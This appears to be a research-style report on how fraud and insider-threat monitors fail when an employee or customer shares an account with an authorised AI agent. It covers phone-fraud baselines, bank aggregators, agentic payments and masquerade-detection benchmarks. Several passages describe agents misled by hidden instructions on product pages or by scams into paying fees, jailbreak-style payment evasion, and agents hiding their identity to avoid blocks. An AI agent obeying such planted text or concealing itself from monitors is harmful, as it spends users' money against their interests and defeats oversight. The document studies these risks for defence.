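The agent's first file is unusual for the account but even less typical of a thief, so it gets a negative score. A negative score raises no alarm and also adds the file to the baseline. Every later file is added too, and the baseline soon describes mostly the agent. A thief who wants contracts can then read them without raising an alarm, because the score is −5.2.

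Meanwhile, the employee's own project files now score +1.5, which is suspicious enough that the monitor may leave them out of the baseline. The rule for leaving out files was meant to keep an intruder from changing the owner's baseline, but it will always exclude the employee's files if the company treats 1.5 as a high score. The employee's normal work can then no longer correct the error.

The middle case offers less protection than it seems to. If thieves take 2% of their files from the archive, the agent's first file scores +0.7, and the monitor might admit it to the baseline only half the time. A single admitted file raises the archive's share of the baseline from 1% to about 6%, so the next one scores −1.1 and is admitted automatically. On average, the rule delays the agent by two files. With a weight of 0.005, it would take three admitted files instead of one, which is still a short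 delay for an agent that opens 200 an hour.

An agent that resembles a thief has the opposite effect. Suppose 2% of the employee's file openings come within 30 seconds of the previous one, compared with 60% of thieves' file openings. The agent's quick reading scores 3.4. Cahill and colleagues add up the scores of different features, so the archive's −0.7 reduces the total only to 2.7. If that counts as high, the monitor never adds the agent's behavior to the employee's baseline, but the agent sets off alarms for as long as it works.

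So the outcome depends on how closely the agent's behavior resembles a thief's, when it should depend on whether the agent or the employee opened the file. The second profile is the part of the method worth keeping. A company could build another profile from agent actions and compare each new event with that as well, but it would first need a set of actions it knew came from agents.

### Being in two places at once

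Carriers also had two checks that needed no baseline. A collision check looks for calls on the same account that overlap in time. A velocity check calculates how fast a caller would have had to travel between consecutive calls. Fawcett and Provost give the example of a call from New York followed 20 minutes later by one from Los Angeles, which would require traveling at more than 7,000 miles an hour. The velocity checks in their hand-built detector used limits of 400 and 600 miles an hour.

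People in the industry considered these checks reliable, yet together they did barely better than never raising an alarm. The 1996 paper suggested that overlaps might be more common among legitimate calls than people thought. Some false alarms turned out to come from dropped calls that reconnected through a cell with a slightly different clock. After Fawcett and Provost corrected for this, the checks were nearly always right when they fired, but they never fired on many days with fraud, since an owner who seldom uses the phone makes few calls that could overlap with a thief's.

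An authorized agent causes the reverse problem. Suppose the employee opens a file in Chicago at 10:00 and the agent opens one from a data center in Virginia, about 600 miles away, at 10:01, which implies a speed of 36,000 miles an hour. The check correctly finds that two actors are using the account, but flagging this as fraud would be a mistake, because the check relies on the carriers' assumption that each account had only one legitimate user. If the agent ran all day, the employee's account would fail the check hundreds of times, and a thief's login would be hard to distinguish from the other failures.

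The company could exempt the data center's addresses, but a thief can rent a server there too. If the agent runs in the employee's own browser, the two appear to be in the same place and the velocity check doesn't flag them. Their activity may still overlap in time, but that is weak evidence of theft once the company allows both to use the account at once.

### Second users who have permission

Family members are an older example of a legitimate second user, but the phone research barely covers them. Fawcett and Provost's records had only two labels, legitimate and fraudulent. If a husband borrowed his wife's phone, his calls counted as legitimate and became part of her baseline. This prevents false alarms, but it can widen the baseline's spread, as the agent's work does. Fawcett and Provost did not measure how much this weakens detection. Purchases by additional cardholders mix in the same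 way if they share a card number, but the bank can tell them apart if each person has a different one.

Fawcett and Provost mention another researcher's suggestion to recognize "at home" and "travel" as separate states of one customer. They thought this could reduce false alarms and knew of nobody working on it. Giving the agent its own baseline would apply the same idea to a second actor.

The best parallel is the bank account aggregator, a service that collects a customer's balances and transactions from several banks and shows them in one place. Many did this by screen scraping, which means logging in with the customer's username and password and copying the data from the page. Like an agent, an aggregator is software that acts under the customer's name with the customer's permission. It is probably easier to recognize than an agent, because it mostly repeats the same steps, while an agent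 chooses what to do next.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, warned about this problem early, in *Bulletin 2001-12* (2001). It said that because customers and aggregators typically log in with the same password, a bank may be unable to tell which of them has logged in, which weakens its access controls and records. The OCC advised banks that ran aggregation services to consider identifying the service to the websites it logged in to. It also recommended keeping records that could trace a transaction from the customer through the aggregator to the other website.

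In figures published by Security Boulevard (2018), Shape Security put aggregators at 20% of a typical bank's traffic and found that they logged in 2.5 times as often as real users. BehavioSec reported cases of up to 25% in *Fintech aggregators and open banking* (Security Boulevard, 2021). Both companies sold tools for detecting this kind of traffic, so they had an interest in reporting large numbers.

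According to BehavioSec, fraud teams often put the aggregators' known addresses on a safe list because they could not investigate so many logins. KrebsOnSecurity, a security news site, reports that some banks also let aggregators see balances and recent transactions without the one-time code required of customers. Thieves could enter passwords stolen from other websites into an app that used an aggregator and look into any bank account where the same password worked.

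In 2019, thieves used aggregation sites to watch and then empty accounts. A company that ran online banking for many smaller institutions temporarily blocked the aggregators. One credit union had several dozen accounts hacked in a week, its security chief told KrebsOnSecurity (2019). The intruders worked in 12-hour stretches and entered a new account every five to ten minutes.

Banks have long argued that they can't easily tell these "robo logins" from hackers, according to American Banker's *JPMorgan Chase moves to block fintechs from screen scraping*. Banks also had commercial reasons to keep aggregators out, so the point is more convincing when an aggregator makes it. In American Banker's *Data aggregators push back against notion they have a fraud problem*, a manager at the aggregator MX Technologies acknowledged that, without transparent access, traffic like MX's gets grouped with malicious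 traffic and makes fraudsters harder to identify.

It is less clear whether aggregator logins led to more fraud. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia told a Senate committee that customers with such logins were at least twice as likely to experience fraud, according to iTnews' *CBA reveals screen scrapers double its customer fraud propensity*. The difference was statistically significant, but the bank did not claim to have shown what caused it. People who give their password to an aggregator may also share it more freely elsewhere. The study also covered only logins that the bank could identify as an aggregator's. InnovationAus' *FinTech screen scraping scrap heats up* reports that an official at Australia's financial regulator had earlier said the regulator knew of no consumer losses from screen scraping, and that several financial technology companies replied that they had read-only access.

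### How Europe made the services identify themselves

The European Union dealt with the problem in the detailed rules for its second Payment Services Directive, known as PSD2. Banks wanted to end screen scraping. In June 2017, the European Banking Federation objected in its *EBF Statement on EU Commission Position on EBA RTS for PSD2* (2017) that a service could still see all of a client's balances even if it identified itself. The objection is fair, but identification could only establish who was accessing the account, not limit what they saw.

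The Commission reached a compromise that November. It kept screen scraping as a fallback, but national authorities could exempt a bank from it, according to Wired-Gov's *European Commission adopts EBA/RTS* (2017). PayTechLaw's *Screen scraping* notes that a service may no longer pretend to be the customer, even when it uses the fallback.

Article 30, in the chapter *Common and Secure Open Standards of Communication*, requires banks to offer an interface through which these services can identify themselves. Under Article 34, quoted in Financial IT's *PSD2 Myth Debunking*, they use a qualified certificate, a digital credential that identifies the connecting company. The bank no longer has to guess from speed or location whether an aggregator is connecting.

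The same regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), also makes banks track a customer's direct logins separately from access through a service. A customer who only wants to see balances and recent payments can usually skip strong authentication, which means proving identity in at least two ways, such as a password and a phone. But the bank must require it the first time the customer uses a service, and again once 180 days have passed. Direct logins have their own 180-day period, so a recent direct login doesn't count for the service.

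The rules on fraud monitoring don't yet make this separation. Article 2 bases monitoring on what is typical of the "payment service user" when the credentials are in normal use, but doesn't specify whether a service's activity counts toward that pattern. Under Article 18, a bank can't treat a payment as low-risk if it finds an abnormal location or behavioral pattern for the payer. A payment that software starts from a data center could be abnormal in both respects. This matters more now that AI agents have begun to shop for people.

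In the United States, the change has come mostly through contracts and technology. KrebsOnSecurity reported in August 2019 that most aggregators were slowly moving from stored passwords to OAuth tokens, which give banks more room to run their own fraud checks when a customer first links an app. The move is not complete. American Banker's *Wells Fargo, PNC tell Trustly to stop screen scraping customer data* describes two large banks still asking an aggregator to get its data through their chosen vendor. Europe is already replacing its rules. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted a new directive and regulation on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to 0.

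A certificate identifies the actor (the company that connects) but not the principal (the customer it acts for). If a thief enters a stolen password in a genuine budgeting app, the bank receives a valid certificate. Strong authentication stops the thief, because the customer has to complete it when linking the service. On later logins, the certificate still shows only which company connected, and the bank has to rely on the company's claim that the customer wanted the connection.

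## What happens to fraud checks when an agent shops or pays?

Unlike account aggregators, which mostly read a customer's balances, a shopping agent spends the customer's money. The merchant and the bank must decide within seconds whether to accept each payment, using fraud models trained on purchases that people made themselves. FICO warns in *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* that the training data for current models contain no agent purchases and that nobody yet has a baseline for normal agent behavior.

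Most of the companies that write about this subject, including FICO, sell fraud-detection software. They largely agree on which signals change, and their explanations are plausible. Their claims about the size of the problem deserve more caution because those claims also advertise their products.

### What each signal shows when an agent buys

Riskified's *Agentic commerce means detecting fraud with less data* divides the data behind a payment decision into three groups. Interaction data cover the device, connection, location and behavior during the visit. Customer data include the name, email address and phone number. Order data cover the goods, quantities and payment type. When an agent buys, the interaction data mostly describe the agent, while the other two groups still largely describe the person it is buying for.

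Signifyd's *What is Agentic Commerce Fraud?* describes a customer who has bought home goods from one retailer for years, usually after browsing and comparing products for a few minutes. The customer then lets an assistant shop with a stored card. The visit is much shorter, includes no browsing and ends in a payment that succeeds on the first attempt. Signifyd expects the retailer's fraud tools to hold this legitimate order for manual review.

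| Signal | What a fraud model usually infers | What the signal shows when an agent buys |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hundreds of orders in seconds come from a malicious bot | An authorized agent can legitimately work that fast |
| Device | A device new to the account may belong to a thief | The AI company's server, or the customer's own device if the agent runs there |
| Location | An order from far away may be theft | Often a data center far from the billing and delivery addresses |
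| Hesitation | Pauses and mouse movements suggest a person | The agent's own pauses, or none if it orders without a browser |
| Time of day | An order at an unusual hour is riskier | When the agent finished its task, even if the customer was asleep |
| Path to checkout | A visit without browsing suggests a script | The agent may have compared products elsewhere |

Ravelin's *Safeguarding agentic commerce* (2026) describes agents that operate a shop's website through a browser as slow, with long pauses and occasional wrong clicks, though their scrolling and cursor movements are still jerky. A rule that looks only for very fast visits would miss them.

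Vendors disagree about whether fraud checks can still rely on a customer's device and location when an agent shops. SEON's *Why Agentic Checkout Moves Retail Fraud Detection Back to the Identity Layer* lists device history and internet address among the signals that remain usable because they belong to the customer. Ravelin says both are lost when the agent runs on an AI company's servers. Ravelin is right about that setup, and SEON's claim holds if the agent runs on the customer's own device, but then neither signal can distinguish the agent from the customer.

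If a shopper logs in and then hands control to an agent on a remote server, the merchant's records look much like those of an account takeover. Ravelin calls this "permissioned account takeover" and advises merchants to check whether their device and location rules block verified agents. It says every order still includes the items, their value, the contact details, the payment method, and the billing and shipping addresses.

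Payment companies can also look beyond a single merchant. Sadanani, in *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce*, explains that Stripe, a payment processor, can no longer rely on signals such as mouse movements or battery level, and instead uses the history of the customer and the payment method across all the businesses it serves. That history helps when an agent first visits a shop for a customer Stripe already knows, but it does not show whether the customer wanted this purchase.

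### How often do merchants refuse legitimate agents?

A false decline occurs when a merchant or bank refuses a legitimate purchase. Nobody appears to have published a measured rate of false declines for purchases by agents. Chargebacks911's *Merchants losing revenue as fraud systems misclassify AI shopping agents* includes a vendor's warning that they will increase, but gives no rate.

The usual figure for false declines across all online shopping also comes from a vendor. Signifyd, citing the research firm Datos Insights, puts them at 1.51% of orders. This average could easily hide a problem with agents. If agents placed 1% of orders and merchants wrongly declined 15% of those, the overall rate would rise only from about 1.5% to 1.6%.

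Agents also make false declines harder to notice. A person whose card is declined will often try again or complain. PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce May Force New Focus on False Declines* points out that an agent may give up or buy from another merchant without the customer learning of the decline. To estimate what share of its declines are false, a merchant could accept a random sample of the agent orders it would normally decline and count how many turn out to be legitimate.

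The evidence is better on whether agents can access online shops at all. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested 555 merchant websites with two kinds of automated visitor that openly identified themselves. Neither could read the home page at 18.9% of the sites. The figure was 29% for retail sites and 43% for travel sites, although the sample included only 35 travel sites. The researchers work for a company with a commercial interest in assessing merchants.

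These refusals blocked access to the merchants' sites rather than declining payments. In a smaller test, three merchants that refused the declared visitors let in an ordinary browser that an AI assistant operated with a person present. Agents may therefore have an incentive not to identify themselves, which would be a problem for anyone who wants to label their actions. This is unconfirmed because the sessions also differed in other ways.

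There is equally little evidence on missed fraud. Sadanani reports that fraud rates have been "near zero" since Stripe launched its agent checkout with several large retailers, but gives no sales volume, comparison rate or number of refused orders. The Paypers' *Riskified webinar key takeaways*, however, describes a test in which Riskified's team placed a deliberately suspicious order through an agent checkout built on a protocol that Stripe developed with OpenAI. The order used a fake email address and a debit card with the wrong billing address, and the payment went through. When the team placed a second order on the same merchant's own website, the merchant declined it and blocked the account. This was a single trial by a company that sells fraud detection, and the first order may have made the second look more suspicious.

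### A test with simulated agents and attacks

*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) tested whether information about the agent improves fraud detection. Ogunsusi, a fraud-risk manager at American Express, started with a public set of about 1.3 million computer-generated card payments, 7,506 of them fraudulent. The simulation attached 1,422 agents to customers' payments and gave each one an identity, a trust score, a spending limit and a permitted scope. It also included 12,317 attack payments of five kinds.

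The fraud model used three sets of features. The basic set described the payment, and the behavioral set compared it with the customer's earlier payments, using measures such as the amount relative to past spending, the hour, the time since the last payment and previous dealings with the merchant. The agent set added the trust and identity scores, the spending limit and the payment's size relative to that limit.

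The average F1 score over ten runs rose from 52.1% with basic features to 67.5% with behavioral ones. F1 balances the fraud a model catches against its false alarms. Agent features raised the score only to 69.5%. The same type of model scored 78.6% in a separate comparison in the study. Ogunsusi does not explain the gap, so the differences between feature sets are more informative than the scores.

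The full system then combined the model's fraud score with rules about the agent's permissions, and approved, reviewed or rejected each payment:

| Simulated attack | What happens | Detected | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious delegation | Someone misuses delegated spending authority | 100% | All rejected |
| Scope violation | The agent acts outside its permitted scope | 100% | All rejected |
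| Abnormal behavior | The agent departs sharply from its expected pattern | 99.77% | 97.79% reviewed |
| Impersonation | An attacker poses as a trusted agent | 99.73% | 83.46% reviewed |
| Compromised agent | An attacker controls or manipulates a legitimate agent | 72.27% | 72.52% reviewed, 27.29% approved |

In the simulation, an agent has a permitted scope, the attack goes outside it, and a rule compares the two. The two perfect scores therefore confirm that the rule works, but they don't show that the system would recognize misuse if the customer had given the agent very broad permissions.

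The simulation is also a poor guide to false alarms. The system sent 1.03% of legitimate payments to review or rejection, but Ogunsusi attached the agents to payments generated for ordinary cardholders. As far as the description shows, the legitimate agents shopped at the cardholders' usual hours and spent their usual amounts. Fraud in these data was more common late at night, so the system could rate a real agent that shopped overnight as riskier than the simulated ones. The study also doesn't separate accounts where both a customer and an agent made purchases.

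### Why a compromised agent is the hard case

A compromised agent has the right credentials, and its payments can stay within the customer's limits. Sardine's *Rethinking Fraud Prevention for Agentic Commerce*, a vendor white paper, describes payments that appear valid at every point where a merchant or bank can check them. The only clue may be that the purchase is unusual for the customer, and an attacker can remove that clue by buying an ordinary product at an ordinary price.

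Scammers can also get money through an agent without stealing its credentials. *ScamWorld* (2026) is a test environment that exposes web agents to online scams. Agents went ahead after raising a concern in 328 of its 1,433 payment episodes (23%), but in only 3 of 360 episodes that involved passwords, card details or access to a wallet. One agent used the user's saved balance to pay an $8 "activation fee" for a supposed job.

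The bank sees that payment as coming from the real customer's real agent. The dishonest party is the seller, so checking the customer's identity more closely wouldn't help. An unusually high amount might raise an alarm, but $8 probably would not. Simulated data can show that a detector recognizes the tricks its designer included, but not how often real attackers use those tricks or how quickly they would change them once the detector was in place.

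### What can anyone observe when software pays software?

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tests detectors on purchases of small online services that agents make without a person approving each payment. Srivastava and Paul, both at the company Gordon AI, based the benchmark's artificial traffic on 1,647 real service listings and 1,068 settled payments. Each payment session belongs to one agent, so the benchmark doesn't test a person and an agent sharing an account.

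They distinguish five levels at which somebody could observe fraud:

- **Agent:** its instructions and its stated reasons for paying.
- **Wire:** the payment request, including the amount and the recipient.
- **Rail:** whether the payment system settled the payment.
- **Counterparty:** whether the seller's price and payment address match what the buyer expects.
- **Principal:** whether the person or company behind the agent authorized this action.

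No single company observes all five. A detector that uses only the agent's reasoning can't detect that someone later replaced the seller's payment address, because the agent receives no information about the change. Srivastava and Paul therefore mark such cases as not applicable instead of counting them as failures.

The benchmark contains twenty classes of fraud. Six break a clear rule, for instance by exceeding a spending limit. In four more, each payment follows the rules but the overall pattern does not, as when someone splits a large payment into several small ones. Six involve a genuine seller who overcharges, adds invented fees or delivers less than promised. The last four concern the agent itself, for instance when it obeys instructions hidden in the text it reads.

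On those last four classes, detectors that read the agent's reasoning did poorly. The jailbreak checks in garak, a security scanner from NVIDIA, caught none of the cases. They did flag a standard jailbreak (a prompt meant to make a model ignore its rules), but a plan to split a payment isn't one. Rules that Srivastava and Paul wrote for payment evasion caught 20% on average and flagged no honest sessions. A language model acting as judge caught 26% but wrongly flagged 13.3% of honest sessions.

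Detectors that examined the payments had more varied results. Using thresholds fitted to each agent's own spending, they caught 90% of payments over an agent's limit and 89% of gradual increases in spending. They also caught every mismatch between claimed and verified identity, though that only requires comparing two names. The whole system flagged 6.5% of honest sessions, and it did no better than chance in eight of the twenty classes. With only about 30 test sessions per class, each percentage could be off by 19 points either way.

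Overcharging was one of the eight, and the detector caught 3% of it. The simulated cheats charged between 1.15 and 1.70 times the quoted price, but about 15% of honest purchases also cost over 1.15 times the quote. The detector's limit ended up at 1.45 times the quote because a lower one would have flagged too many honest sellers. As with the pooled baseline, legitimate behavior varied so widely that theft could go unflagged.

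Fraud checks can also cost more than the payments they protect. The median payment in the real data was $0.007, and Srivastava and Paul assume that a human review costs $1, or 143 times as much. Running the detectors on the test traffic would cost $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect $18 of payments. Even at ten cents a review, the total cost would exceed the value of the payments.

This constraint applies only to very small payments. The detectors break even when the median payment is about five cents, so a merchant could still afford to have someone check an agent's $40 grocery order. For tiny payments, Srivastava and Paul suggest reviewing an agent once enough evidence has built up against it. That requires a record of which agent made each payment, which their real data had for every settled payment. If several agents and a person paid under one name, nobody could add up the evidence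 against any of them.

### How payment companies mark an agent's purchase

Card networks and payment companies now offer several ways to identify agents and record what customers authorized. In October 2025, Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol, in which approved agents digitally sign their requests. Each request indicates that the agent wants to look up or buy a specific product and whether the customer already has an account with the merchant, and it can also include payment details.

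The agent signs its request with a private key that only it should hold. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells the merchant to rebuild the signed text from the request and check the signature with the agent's public key. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, merchants check signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents.

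Stripe's Shared Payment Token lets an agent pay with a customer's saved card without seeing the card number. According to Stripe's *Defend against customer abuse, from sign-up to usage*, the token also carries risk signals, such as the likelihood that the card is stolen. These signals restore some of the information the merchant loses when the customer never visits its website.

Other systems record the customer's instructions. Mastercard announced one in March 2026. Its *Verifiable Intent* describes a single record that confirms which cardholder authorized the agent, what they asked for, and what happened between the agent and the merchant. If the cardholder is present, the record also confirms that they approved the shopping cart.

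Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses signed authorizations called mandates. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, explain how they work when the customer is absent. Suppose a customer wants running shoes for no more than $120:

1. The customer approves these limits on a trusted screen, which produces signed "open" mandates that also name the agent's public key.
2. The agent chooses a pair, and the merchant signs the final checkout, including the price.
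3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both contain the same hash, a short code computed from the merchant's signed checkout.
4. The merchant and the company that provides the payment credential check the signatures, the hash and the customer's limits.

If someone changes the price after the merchant signs, the hash no longer matches and the payment fails. When the customer is present, they approve the final checkout themselves, so the process doesn't need open mandates.

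The signatures don't protect the decision the agent makes before signing. A dishonest seller could put false claims or hidden instructions on a product page and persuade the agent to buy poor shoes for $119, and the purchase would still pass every check. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high-risk in at least one setup. They demonstrated all eight on a system they built themselves, because no complete public deployment was available.

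A mandate limits what a compromised agent can spend. If the customer authorized one pair of shoes for up to $120, the loss can't exceed $120, whether or not a fraud model flags the purchase. Broad instructions such as "buy whatever the household needs" provide much less protection.

### A verified agent can still work for a fraudster

SEON mainly objects that these protocols, like Europe's certificates for aggregators, verify the agent but not the customer, who may be paying with a stolen card. SEON would still treat a $400 order as high-risk if it came with a three-day-old email address, an internet phone number and no other trace of the customer online. Ravelin similarly recommends assessing the agent and the user separately, since either can be dishonest.

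The objection is correct, but SEON's remedy can miss a thief who takes over an established account, because the thief also gets its ten-year-old email address and long purchase history. If the thief can approve purchases from that account, the mandate will also carry the customer's name. The merchant would then have to detect the fraud from the order itself, for example from a new delivery address or goods the customer never buys.

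Customers can also falsely claim that an agent acted without permission. Srivastava and Paul expect this to be the easiest fraud wherever buyers can reverse payments. A signed mandate that covers the purchase makes the claim harder to sustain, but it helps less in disputes about what the seller promised. At the four merchants that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues examined closely, the agent had the only record of the terms displayed before purchase.

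## What does insider-threat research show about shared accounts?

Insider-threat research studies harm done through access that an organization has granted, and it distinguishes two kinds of attacker. *A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research*, by Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo, calls them traitors and masqueraders. A traitor misuses their own authorized access, while a masquerader uses somebody else's account, usually with stolen credentials.

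Behavioral monitoring is much better suited to detecting masqueraders than traitors, who can do damage while behaving much as usual. Ben Salem and colleagues write that "behavior is not something that can be easily stolen." A masquerader has the victim's password but probably doesn't know the victim's habits.

The employee's contract-checking agent fits neither description. Masquerade detectors, like the phone-fraud detectors, look for any second actor. This research therefore helps in judging how well software can detect a second actor, but much less in deciding what to do about one that has permission. None of the experiments below involved a person and an AI agent sharing an account.

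### The Unix experiments

In *Computer Intrusion*, Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001) created what became the standard test of masquerade detection. They recorded 15,000 commands from each of about 70 users of Unix, an operating system people often control by typing commands. They picked 50 users at random as victims and used the other 20 as masqueraders.

Each victim's record had 150 blocks of 100 commands. The detectors learned a baseline profile from the first 50 blocks, which, as far as the researchers knew, contained only the victim's commands. In each of the remaining 100 blocks, a masquerader had a 1% chance of appearing and, once present, an 80% chance of staying for the next block. This produced 40 intrusions, which made up just under 5% of the data. The people running the detectors didn't know where the intrusions were.

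The masqueraders were ordinary users doing their own work, so their commands contained no obvious signs of an attack. Schonlau and colleagues considered this a worst case.

*Masquerade detection augmented with error analysis* (Maxion and Townsend, 2004) later applied a different method, a naive Bayes classifier, to the same data. The classifier ignores the order of commands and uses only how often each one occurs. The table combines both sets of results, using figures that Ben Salem and colleagues compiled.

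| Method | What it checks | False alarms | Intruder blocks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands new to the account, especially ones few people use | 1.4% | 60.6% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Which command follows which | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Longer sequences, or plain frequencies if many commands are new | 3.2% | 50.7% |
| Compression | How well new commands compress alongside the old ones | 5.0% | 65.8% |
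| Sequence-match | Similarity to earlier runs of ten commands | 3.7% | 63.2% |
| IPAM | How often the next command is among four predicted ones | 2.7% | 58.9% |
| Naive Bayes, profile updated | How often each command occurs | 1.3% | 38.5% |
| Naive Bayes, profile fixed | How often each command occurs | 4.6% | 33.8% |

The first four methods were supposed to have a false-alarm rate of 1%, but none did. The one-step Markov method missed the fewest intruders, yet it still raised about two false alarms for every true one, even though nearly one block in 20 came from an intruder, a far higher share than there would be in a real company.

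Detection was also slow. At a 1% false-alarm rate, most methods caught 15% to 30% of intrusions after the first block and 40% to 50% after about ten blocks, or 1,000 commands. An agent processing 200 files an hour would process 1,000 in five hours.

Maxion and Townsend's method caught 61.5% of intruder blocks, compared with 39.4% for the uniqueness method at almost the same false alarm rate. They also reported encouraging results with sequences of only 10 commands. But when they analyzed the errors, they found a serious flaw in this type of data that hinders detection.

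In Schonlau and colleagues' data, every block belonged entirely to the victim or entirely to the masquerader, partly because it was unclear how to score an alarm on a mixed block. If an employee and an agent worked in a shared account at the same time, almost all blocks would be mixed. For example, if the employee opened 20 files an hour and the agent opened 200, a block of 100 file openings would contain about nine by the employee.

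The dataset also includes commands that nobody typed. When a user ran a script, the log recorded every command in it under that user's name. The user profiles therefore mixed typed and scripted commands in unknown proportions. Detection was still possible, since a person's scripts can be as distinctive as their typing, but an agent's steps vary more than a script's.

Another objection to the Unix tests is that recognizing a different author is not the same as recognizing an attack. *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search Behavior Modeling Approach* describes a test on Windows data that its researchers collected to study attacks. Their model of how people search a computer detected every masquerader with 1.4% false positives. Searching is a plausible sign of an attack because a thief who doesn't know where the valuable files are has to look around. An agent working in unfamiliar folders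 has to look around too, so a monitor based on searching might well flag it.

### What happened when profiles kept learning

The detectors could update their profiles during the Unix test, which risked adding an intruder's commands to the victim's profile. Schonlau and colleagues restricted the updates to reduce this risk. The uniqueness method was particularly sensitive to contamination, so it learned only from blocks that scored well below the alarm threshold. The one-step Markov method added only the middle block of three in a row that raised no alarm.

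Updating improved the uniqueness and hybrid Markov methods but made compression and sequence-match worse. Compression got worse because, as a precaution, it never learned from blocks that looked unusual. Its average score and alarm threshold therefore both fell, and eventually the victim's normal variation looked like an intrusion. Schonlau and colleagues write that all the methods had this problem to some degree.

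The same thing can happen with file counts. Suppose a monitor flags any hour more than two standard deviations above the mean and leaves flagged hours out of its baseline. The employee's limit starts at 30 files. Each recalculation omits the busiest hours, which lowers the limit until it settles at about 28.6. If the employee's counts follow a normal curve, the share of their own hours that trigger a false alarm rises from 2.3% to 4.2%. A monitor that excludes unusual hours can therefore avoid learning the agent's behavior and still have a distorted baseline for the employee.

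Naive Bayes with profile updating raised fewer false alarms and missed more intruders than the version without it. This may be because some masqueraders' commands entered the profiles, but a different alarm threshold would also produce that pattern.

Masqueraders supplied less than 5% of the test data in these experiments, while the contract-checking agent supplies 81% of the file events on its account. An update rule that tolerates the lower level of contamination could easily fail at the higher one.

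### The CERT datasets

Researchers later moved from Unix commands to data from simulated companies. The most widely used data come from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and include logins, emails, web visits, file access and removable drive use. One version, r4.2, covers 1,000 employees over 18 months. *Insight-LLM* (Song and Zheng, 2025) counts 32.8 million activities in r4.2, including 7,316 malicious ones by 70 insiders. A larger version, r5.2, has 2,000 employees, 79.9 million activities and 99 insiders.

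Song and Zheng group the activities by user and divide them into sessions that run from logon to logoff, which treats everything in a session as the named user's work. This is a problem when two people use the same login, but not when they use the same computer under their own logins, because the log still separates them.

In one CERT scenario, a disgruntled administrator installs a keylogger, a program that records keystrokes, on a supervisor's computer and then misuses the supervisor's credentials to cause panic. The log would presumably show those actions under the supervisor's name. The dataset's creators know who took them because they wrote the scenario, but a monitor that learns one baseline per name would compare the administrator's actions with the supervisor's past behavior.

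High scores on CERT should also be interpreted carefully. Song and Zheng report that their detector found 96.8% of malicious activity in r4.2, with a precision (the share of alarms that are real) of 96.3% and a false positive rate of 4.8%. Across all 32.8 million activities, that false positive rate would produce about 1.6 million false alarms, and only about one alarm in 220 would be real. The reported precision must therefore come from a test with a much higher proportion of attacks.

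CERT's labels separate malicious activity from normal activity. They don't record whether a person or a program performed a normal action, and the data predate today's AI agents.

### A login recorded under the victim's name

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) is a newer test in which investigators must work out when activity is recorded under the wrong name. It simulates 51 days at a company and gives AI investigators 2,904 records to examine, 106 of which relate to threats.

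In one attack, an employee, Jax, phones a colleague, Chris, and tricks him into giving up his credentials. Seventeen minutes later, someone logs in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar Mac on a home internet connection. The log records this login under Chris's name, so an investigator who looks only at Jax's records will find the phone call but not the login. Flynt therefore argues that analyzing one named actor at a time cannot detect the attack.

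This follows from how Flynt designed the scenario, and the experiment didn't test it. All ten AI models detected the attack, but the test gave them records that linked the call to the login. We don't know how many would have found the connection unaided.

Eight of the ten models classified Chris, the victim, as suspicious or a likely threat. Some did so even after noting that he had logged in normally from his usual devices that day. The other two, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, compared the strange login with Chris's history and concluded that somebody else was using his account. Chris normally used a phone and approved logins with a tap, while the intruder used a Mac and a one-time code. Chris's own work had also continued as usual.

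The result comes from ten attempts at only one case, a single attack at one simulated company. But it illustrates how an alarm can correctly flag an account and still point to the wrong person. An employee who shares an account with an agent faces the same risk, because they may have to answer for files that the agent opened.

The reasoning that cleared Chris would be less useful if he had an agent. Flynt argues that one person can't plausibly run two simultaneous sessions on mismatched devices. A person with an agent on a remote server would fail that test every working day, and would also fail the phone carriers' velocity check. The investigator would still have to work out whether the second actor was the agent or Jax.

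Flynt's "ghost logins", successful logins with no chat messages, emails or other work afterward, have a similar weakness. In the simulation, such a login suggests that something is wrong, but an agent that logs in at night, reads contracts and sends no messages could match the description too.

### A company where every employee is an agent

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, used language-model agents to create a test dataset called ChimeraLog. The agents played all the employees of a simulated technology company, financial firm and medical institution, each with a staff of 20, for a month. They wrote emails, held meetings and carried out 15 types of attack, four of them as masqueraders.

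ChimeraLog was harder for detectors than CERT. The abstract reports average F1 scores of 0.83 on ChimeraLog and 0.99 on CERT. The detailed results for the four detectors average about 0.76 and 0.93, but the gap is nearly the same.

Detectors also performed poorly when the setting changed. Three of the four flagged everything as an attack when trained on CERT and tested on ChimeraLog. This is a reason to avoid buying a monitor that learned normal behavior elsewhere. The result may also be relevant when an agent joins an account, because the monitor's training data didn't include the agent's behavior, though Yu and colleagues did not test that.

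ChimeraLog can't show what happens on a shared account. Each simulated employee has a separate account and computing environment, and no humans work at the company, so the data contain no human activity to separate from the agents' activity.

Five security experts rated samples of the logs for realism on a five-point scale. ChimeraLog averaged 4.20, compared with 4.25 for TWOS, a dataset recorded from real people in a student competition, and 1.78 for CERT. The experts evidently found the agents' records about as realistic as the humans'. They weren't trying to tell the two apart, so the ratings don't show whether they could have.

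No public dataset appears to cover accounts shared by people and AI agents and label who performed each action. Without one, vendors and researchers can't measure how often a monitor mistakes a thief for the agent or flags the agent's own actions as theft.

### Administrator, service and clinical accounts

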